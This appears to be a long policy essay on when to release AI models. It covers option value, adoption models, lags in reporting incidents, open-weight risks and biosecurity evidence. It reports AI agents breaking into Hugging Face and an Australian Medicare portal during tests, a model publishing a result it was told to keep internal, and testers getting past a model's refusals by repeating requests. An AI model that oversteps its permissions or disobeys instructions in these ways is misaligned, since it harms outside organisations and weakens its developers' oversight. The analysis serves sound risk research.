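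Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on land that nobody could restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that waiting has an extra value, called option value, if a planner will learn more later and cannot undo the project. This value exists even for a planner with no particular dislike of risk, because someone who waits can still use what they learn.

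Suppose a developer can release an AI model now or in a year. Releasing it now earns $10 million in the first year, during which the model does no harm. After that, the model has a 60% chance of proving safe and earning a further $100 million, and a 40% chance of proving harmful and costing $120 million if the developer can't withdraw it.

If the developer will know by the end of the year whether the model is safe, waiting is better than releasing now. The developer can then release only a safe model, so waiting has an expected value of 60% of $100 million, or $60 million. Releasing now has an expected value of $10 million + $60 million − $48 million, or $22 million. If the developer ignored the possibility of learning, releasing now would look better, because the same gamble a year later is worth only $12 million. The option value is the difference between $60 million and $12 million, or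 $48 million.

This result depends on the assumptions that the developer can't withdraw the model and that the developer learns the answer without releasing it. The table shows what happens when either assumption changes.

| | Knowledge comes with time | Knowledge comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw the model | Release now: $70 million; wait: $60 million | Release now: $70 million; wait: $12 million |
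| Developer cannot withdraw it | Release now: $22 million; wait: $60 million | Release now: $22 million; wait: $12 million |

Waiting is better only when release is irreversible and knowledge comes with time.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that had adopted it would then be unable to switch back. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and extend adoption as confidence grows.

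Confidence grows because each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none is coming. In one worked example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule for updating this belief, ten years without a disaster reduce the chance to about 13%, and 20 years reduce it to about 8%. They also assume that half the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology improves slightly faster than the old one, and almost 60 if its advantage is larger.

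Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows in proportion to what the technology can do, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. The conclusion reverses when the harms are smaller than the technology's output, and faster progress then favours wider adoption.

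They also show that private companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. The same problem applies to the extra elicitation, which would cost $5 million and reduce expected losses by $15 million. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would save just $1.5 million, so it would rationally decline to do the tests, even though society would see a net gain of $10 million.

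Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a disaster at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. They defend this by arguing that many misuses "can be gradually recognized without widespread adoption". In their conclusion, they concede that early use may speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few industries, but that early use may also add to the risk.

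### Gans's case for learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that a regulator sees evidence of harm only if people use the technology. The chance of seeing that evidence equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. If a tenth of them have adopted a harmful technology, the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the harm in the first period.

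Let B be the benefit of full adoption in each of two periods, D the damage if the technology is harmful, m the chance that it is, and δ the weight given to the second period. D is larger than B, so nobody would knowingly adopt a harmful technology. If the regulator can reverse adoption, full use brings an expected B − mD in the first period. It also reveals the truth, so the regulator continues only if the technology is safe, which adds δ(1 − m)B. Adoption is worthwhile when the total is positive, or when

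m < (1 + δ)B/(D + δB).

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the payoff gives a plus.)

With B = 1, D = 4 and δ = 0.9, a regulator who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25%. The prospect of learning raises that limit to about 39%. If the chance is between 25% and about 39%, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether harm occurs.

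If adoption is irreversible, using the technology more widely teaches more but also leaves less to save. When x is the share adopted in the first period, and the regulator would go on to full adoption after no bad news, the expected payoff is

(x + δ)(B − mD) + δm(D − B)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. The regulator discovers a harmful technology with probability x and can then protect the remaining share, 1 − x. Learning therefore has no value at x = 0, when the regulator discovers nothing, or at x = 1, when no share remains to protect.

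With the same figures as before, an optimistic regulator who puts the chance of harm at 20% should adopt fully if it expects to learn nothing, but only about 69% in the first period if it expects to learn. A mildly pessimistic regulator who puts the chance at 27% should adopt none without learning, but about 45% with it. If the regulator puts the chance above about 29%, it should not adopt at all.

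Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and attributes Acemoglu and Lensman's result to it. When he puts lab learning into his own analysis, the case for speeding up adoption disappears. Under lab learning, an optimistic regulator should delay adoption if it is irreversible, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people learn, while reversibility determines how serious a mistake is.

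### Which account fits hidden capabilities

Gans has the stronger case on harms that depend on how people behave. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples. No laboratory can reproduce a school system's reaction to a chatbot. OpenAI's early surprises with GPT-3 also support his case.

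Dangerous technical abilities fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption more closely, because a few expert testers may find them sooner than millions of ordinary users would. But a pause helps only if the developer uses it to search for them, or if outsiders improve elicitation methods in the meantime.

Neither analysis fits a sudden catastrophe very well, because both assume that damage continues while people use the technology and stops when it is switched off. A release that can be reversed can still cause permanent harm. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, a hosted model, within hours, but that wouldn't retrieve stolen data or bring back anyone who had died. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their method of subtracting damages from output may not apply to existential risk.

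### Harm that ends before the developer knows

Some harm is complete long before the developer responds. The formula for steady harm doesn't fit these cases, because it assumes that a quicker response always prevents some harm. If an attack takes three days and the developer needs nine to learn of it, learning of it in five would still prevent none of the harm. The developer would have to act within the three days.

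In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. The next day it linked the activity to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment.

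OpenAI therefore started containment on the day it made the connection, a week after the attack had ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had stopped the attack two days after detecting it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Spread evenly over three days, that would be about four a minute. At that pace, the organisation under attack is better placed than the developer to limit the damage, if it notices the attack.

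OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and responders traced the activity to the same type of evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline for repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. So the reporting lag can include time when the developer has the evidence but hasn't recognised what it means.

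The delay was much longer after an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

- On 19 June, the agent gained access while researching medical spending.
- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident.
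- On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff saw the email, and on 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability.

That confirmation came 88 days after the access. The agency took only five of those days, so a faster agency would have made little difference. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, Jose and Thomas (2026) report that the Australian prime minister criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and concedes that it should have handled its response better.

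The first report was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that later in September the company listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. A developer may therefore need to correct its account of an incident after notifying the people affected.

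Anthropic had a similar delay. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest incident therefore became public three to four months after it happened. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed such incidents.

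The known harm in the two OpenAI cases was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen anyone's medical records. The harm was limited mainly because the agents were looking for answers to a test or a research question, and it had little to do with how quickly OpenAI responded. A criminal with the same access for the same number of days could have done far more harm.

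### Exposure before release

All these incidents happened during internal training or testing. OpenAI (2026) says that the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. An exposure window that starts at release would therefore include no exposure to that model, although the attack had already harmed outsiders.

The public also couldn't help find the problem, because nobody outside OpenAI was using the prototype. Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack. OpenAI found the Medicare access only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the attack. For a model that can act through tools, it makes more sense to start the window when it first runs with them.

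Extra elicitation also has a cost that the $5 million doesn't include. Testers turn off some safeguards for this work, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If an extra round of testing had a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage outside the company, its expected cost would rise by $1 million. The testing would still be worthwhile in the example of the irreversible loss, but a careless test of a very capable model could cost more than it saved.

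Internal use can also reveal what formal tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that had not appeared in OpenAI's existing tests. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. The company presents this as support for iterative deployment. The process resembles Gans's partial adoption, with a few employees in place of the public.

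Even that small trial had an effect OpenAI could not reverse. The model had instructions to share a result only inside the company, but it published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already copied the idea, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. The information was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled dangerous information either.

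Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimates that at least ten weeks passed before OpenAI told the public about this incident. The law puts little pressure on companies to disclose incidents sooner. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. Mackenzie Arnold, whom Transformer quotes, thinks even the Hugging Face attack would apparently not have been reportable under that law.

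OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers some of the risk before release. A model that reaches "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But OpenAI first has to recognise that a model has reached "Critical", and it measures cyber ability with the same kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

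## Open weights, which cannot be recalled

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can search for hidden capabilities more thoroughly than users of a hosted model can. But the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and it cannot block a dangerous capability in copies people have already downloaded. Relying on users therefore works better for finding hidden capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones, but it works worse for reporting them and does almost nothing to help correct them.

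### Wider search and weaker reporting

Most users of a hosted model can change only their prompts. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, train away its refusals, connect it to any tool and study its internal activity. Honest researchers gain a lot from this, because on a hosted model they might stop at a refusal or lose their accounts for persisting.

Users can start searching for a model's capabilities soon after its weights are released. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. About a week later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested it separately and found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. However, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged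 it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release.

The developer of an open model can learn of public findings like these as easily as the developer of a hosted one, but secret discoveries are harder for it to catch because it cannot monitor private use. Anthropic could detect the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its systems. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, probably only the victims could have noticed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same point about accounts that Anthropic banned and reported after they had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

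Some people run open models on servers rented from another company, and that company could monitor for misuse. But a user who wants to hide misuse can choose a host that doesn't monitor for it, or buy the hardware.

### Copies that stay in use

Copies can spread within days. Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. By 6 September the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. One organisation may download the files many times, so there are probably far fewer separate copies than downloads, but a recall would have to reach every copy.

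If a developer takes the files down and publishes a safer version, honest users may switch to it, but people who want the dangerous capability keep the old one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, concludes that publishing weights permanently removes a developer's ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model.

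Because open weights cannot be recalled, it helps much less if an honest person finds the capability first. In the earlier example, where misusers alone would take 300 days on average to find a capability, quick correction after an honest discovery held the overall chance of misuse to 29%. With open weights, an honest discovery does not stop misusers. If they keep searching at the same rate, there is a 99.8% chance that one of them will find the capability within five years. Publishing the discovery would warn defenders, but it might also give misusers the method sooner.

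### Five years of exposure

The earlier example of an irreversible loss had a 5% chance of a miss, a daily hazard of 1 in 100,000 and a loss of $1 trillion. With a 60-day window, the expected loss was $30 million. If the window lasts five years, the chance of disaster after a miss rises to 1.8% and the expected loss rises to about $900 million, roughly 30 times as much.

Halving the chance of a miss would then save about $450 million. A developer that bore the full cost of the harm should pay $5 million for extra elicitation even if it had only a 2% chance of achieving that.

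Five years is arbitrary, since weights don't expire. The daily hazard is also unlikely to stay constant. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Exposure | Chance of disaster after a miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days, constant hazard | 0.06% | $30 million |
| Five years, hazard halves every year | 0.5% | $250 million |
| Five years, constant hazard | 1.8% | $900 million |
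| Five years, hazard doubles every year | 15% | $7.5 billion |
| No end, constant hazard | 100% | $50 billion |

The hazard might rise as people invent better elicitation methods and computing gets cheaper, or fall as defences improve. Defenders can run the same open model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds, until it finds no more. The model would then effectively stop being a threat to those systems, unless someone later built a tool or fine-tuned a version that let it find flaws the defenders had missed. Systems whose owners never install the fixes would remain vulnerable.

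The release of better models gives less protection than one might expect. People usually switch to them, but an attacker using an unrestricted open model can't switch to a hosted model that refuses the request. The attacker stops needing the old model once someone publishes another open model that is at least as useful, and the danger then continues with the new model.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

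Before publishing weights, a developer can try to do to the model what a capable attacker might do after release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch.

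The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then trained it separately in two fields:

- For biology, they taught it to use a web browser more effectively and trained it on specialist material, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors.
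- For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line with hacking tools and trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with browsing. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

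In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers tried several other elicitation methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

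OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

This is a much more realistic test for an open model than measuring how often the released version refuses, but it gives only a lower bound on what the model can be made to do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker in 2028 could fix all of these shortcomings and use methods that nobody had invented in 2025.

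Z.ai's experience suggests that further training can sometimes make a model much more capable. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to later training. In the company's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed faster than the company had expected.

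The comparison with gpt-oss is imperfect because Z.ai may have spent far more on this training than OpenAI's imagined attacker could. Still, Z.ai announced the improvement about two months after publishing the weights of GLM-5.2, so a tester who judged the model by its June score would have greatly underestimated what further training could achieve.

### Training a model without the knowledge

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so the developer doesn't need to discover every method that might elicit it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch.

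Their full filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list related to biological threats. If it found at least two, a small language model judged whether the document was about a dangerous subject. Both stages together used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

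The researchers then tested the models on biology that was relevant to weapons but not especially dangerous. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, and in one question format they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

To simulate an attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects, using about 305 million tokens (words and word fragments) over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text.

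The attack took only 17 hours on two advanced chips, and the researchers concede that a determined attacker could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get. The biology material used in the attack came from a wider collection of data and tests, on which its creators had reported spending over $200,000.

The filtered models also did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the passage with a search tool, the model may give little extra help. That is reasonable for simple facts, but a model that can explain and apply a difficult paper might still help a novice considerably.

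The researchers used small models that they had not trained to hold conversations or carry out long tasks, and they tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It is unclear how well the result would hold for a much larger model. Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and a similarly capable model trained without that reduction.

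Filtering training data is probably a poor fit for cyber capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to work for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer could hardly remove without making the model much less useful.

### What developers tested in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines ran a similar test before releasing two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities. It also tested for dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful responses to text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. One looked for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and another for signs that the model would deceive or sabotage. The company concluded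 that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that vetted security partners took part. The model's Hugging Face page gives its scores on hacking tests but no results from this safety evaluation.

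Two weeks is a short time to search for hidden capabilities. Heelan's discovery of a Linux flaw with o3 became public 36 days after the model's release. But the two-week delay may have helped defenders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects before its weights were public, including one from 1981. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. Even if those numbers are accurate, finding the flaws protects users only after maintainers fix them and users install the fixes, and two weeks leaves little time for either.

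Outside testers have found weak safeguards on other leading open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or helping with offensive cyber operations.

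### Whether openness helps defenders

Supporters of open weights argue that they help defenders as well as attackers. CBS News reported that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models. The companies acknowledged that the models carry real risks but argued that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that many of these models run on.

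Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights a strong example. When it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable classified its analysis of the attackers' code as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies one as GLM-5.2 and quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

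In the same article, Papadatos, from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He argues that a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

The example shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. Hosted models could meet part of this need if developers gave vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. However, the developer would have to approve each organisation in time, which is not necessary with an open model.

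Open models are also valuable for research. *Deep Ignorance* released its models so that others could study them. Such research can make later models safer, but it can't correct the copies of a dangerous model that people already have.

### Added risk over existing models

Many developers argue that a release should be judged by the risk it adds to what people can already use. If an attacker can already get the same help from another open model, withholding the new one prevents very little. This was a major consideration in the decisions to publish gpt-oss and Inkling. Anthropic made the same argument for a hosted model, defending Fable 5 partly by showing that other models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

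The argument is sound for a single release but can fail for a series. Suppose each of ten releases adds one in a million to the daily chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the chance that testing missed the capability is still 5%. Over five years, each release adds about $90 million to the expected loss, which its developer might consider small, but all ten add about $900 million. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers judge absolute as well as added risk, so that a series of small steps does not lead to "High" or "Critical" capabilities.

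Added risk is also hard to measure when capabilities are hidden. Two open models with the same test scores may differ in an ability that nobody tested. The comparison depends on how hard the testers try with each model. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open competitors, so they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case and, if anything, exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added. A developer that tested its own model casually and its competitors thoroughly would instead make its release look safer than it was.

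### Four to seven months of warning

Open models have generally trailed the best hosted models, so a dangerous capability should usually appear first in a model that its developer can withdraw, which would give defenders time to prepare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress with an index combining many tests, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

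For cyber capabilities, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

| Source and test | Open model | Comparable hosted models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available since January 2026 | Best hosted models | 4 months on average |
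| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best hosted models | 6–7 months |

These figures don't establish that the lag is still shrinking, because AISI and Epoch used different tests. The true lag may also be shorter than AISI measured, because AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI also estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could try the weaker model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

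Within four months, or about 120 days, someone has to discover the capability on a hosted model and defenders have to respond. If discovery takes 36 days, as it did with the unknown Linux flaw, defenders have about 85 days left. Fixing a flaw in the Chromium browser took an average of 81 days in the bug-bounty study, which would leave almost no time to install the fix. If discovery takes three months, as it did with Claude Sonnet 3.7's ability to find a similar Linux flaw, defenders have only about 30 days left. A seven-month lag would be enough in both cases, but not for a capability that stayed hidden for six months, like GPT-4o's chess ability, and then took as long to address as a browser flaw takes to fix.

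So a lag of this length may be enough for capabilities that users find easily and for software with active maintainers. It is less likely to be enough for capabilities that require a new technique, and the public record probably understates how long those take to find. Safeguards on hosted models can also delay discovery by honest users during the months when it would be most useful. An open model trained differently from its hosted competitors may also have an ability that none of them has shown.

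Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a favourable case for relying on the lag before open models catch up, because a few organisations could start using it to repair their software in April 2026. If open models keep trailing by six to seven months, one could match it in October or November 2026. But AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

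Hosted models may help open models catch up. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal "distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. Axios reported the claim without confirming it, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. Releasing a hosted model gives defenders an early warning, but if the claim is true, it also gives competitors training material that helps them build an open equivalent sooner.

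## Catastrophic misuse, where one event may be too many

The months before open models catch up help defenders only if someone notices the danger in that time, and with biological weapons there may be no sign of it before an attack.

A developer learns easily from a failure as visible as GPT-4o's flattery, but biological misuse is harder to detect. Very few people try to make a biological weapon, and those who do need months of laboratory work away from the model. If that work ends in an attack, nothing about the attack shows that a model helped.

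Suppose someone gets useful advice from a model in January, works in a laboratory until August and then carries out an attack. Even if the developer learned of this the same day and blocked the capability within an hour, the block would come seven months too late. The developer might also be unable to confirm that its model was involved. Under the 30-day rule that Anthropic set for Fable 5's records, the January conversations would be gone by March unless the company had flagged and kept them. The attack would be the single irreversible loss in the earlier calculation, and it may also be how the developer first discovers the capability.

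A failed attack may go unrecognised. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but no one is known to have fallen ill. The authorities learned what the cult had done only after its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later.

### Safeguards before proof

In 2025 two leading developers added safeguards before they had proof that their models could help with biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which adds stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to need these measures but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule it out.

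In a June statement on biology, OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, which in this field means being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. A month later, OpenAI applied this reasoning to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as "High", though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

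These decisions fit a principle OpenAI had set out in its general account of safety in March 2025. The company wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it looks for ways to observe dangerous behaviours safely in secure tests if they have not yet appeared in the world.

The decisions also reversed the burden of proof. Google DeepMind's procedure leaves out safeguards after a low test score, but Anthropic and OpenAI added them because they doubted they could safely conclude that their models lacked the dangerous capability. Adding safeguards in this way gives some protection against under-elicitation, since the developer does not have to find the capability first. But a developer is unlikely to add precautionary filters in a field where nobody has thought of a danger.

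Precaution also burdens people, largely honest biologists, as with Fable 5's biology filters. Learning from users works well when a filter is too strict, because a researcher notices at once when a harmless question triggers it and has every reason to complain. Someone who gets dangerous help keeps quiet. A developer can therefore start with strict safeguards and learn from users which ones to relax, but if it starts with loose ones, it may never hear which it should have tightened.

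### A trial with 153 novices

When Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions, there was little public evidence about whether AI models help people do real laboratory work. Most studies had tested written answers and plans, and the few laboratory studies were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test.

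The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to both AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

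The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 79.7% succeeding with AI and 62.5% without. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

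Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

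The main result is weak evidence against a moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. Only about 6% finished, so if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had roughly a 36% chance of detecting it.

The participants' records suggest some reasons for the modest effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for manual skills that are easier to copy than to read about. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Perhaps the models could not help much with this kind of work, or perhaps they could have helped more but novices could not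 get that help from them. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, a skilled user might get considerably more from the same models.

### What the trial says about later models

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, and the participants used it without its safety filters, so the result is relevant to Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3. If the average effect on novices was as small as it looks, those filters may have prevented little. But Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide. Newer models had been released by then, two of them while the trial was still running.

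The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by novices after four hours of training in how to use AI, not to those later models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, citing newer models built for biology and the possibility of connecting a model to tools that automate laboratory work.

In other ways the trial was easier than reality. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. So the low completion rates may overstate how many novices would succeed by themselves.

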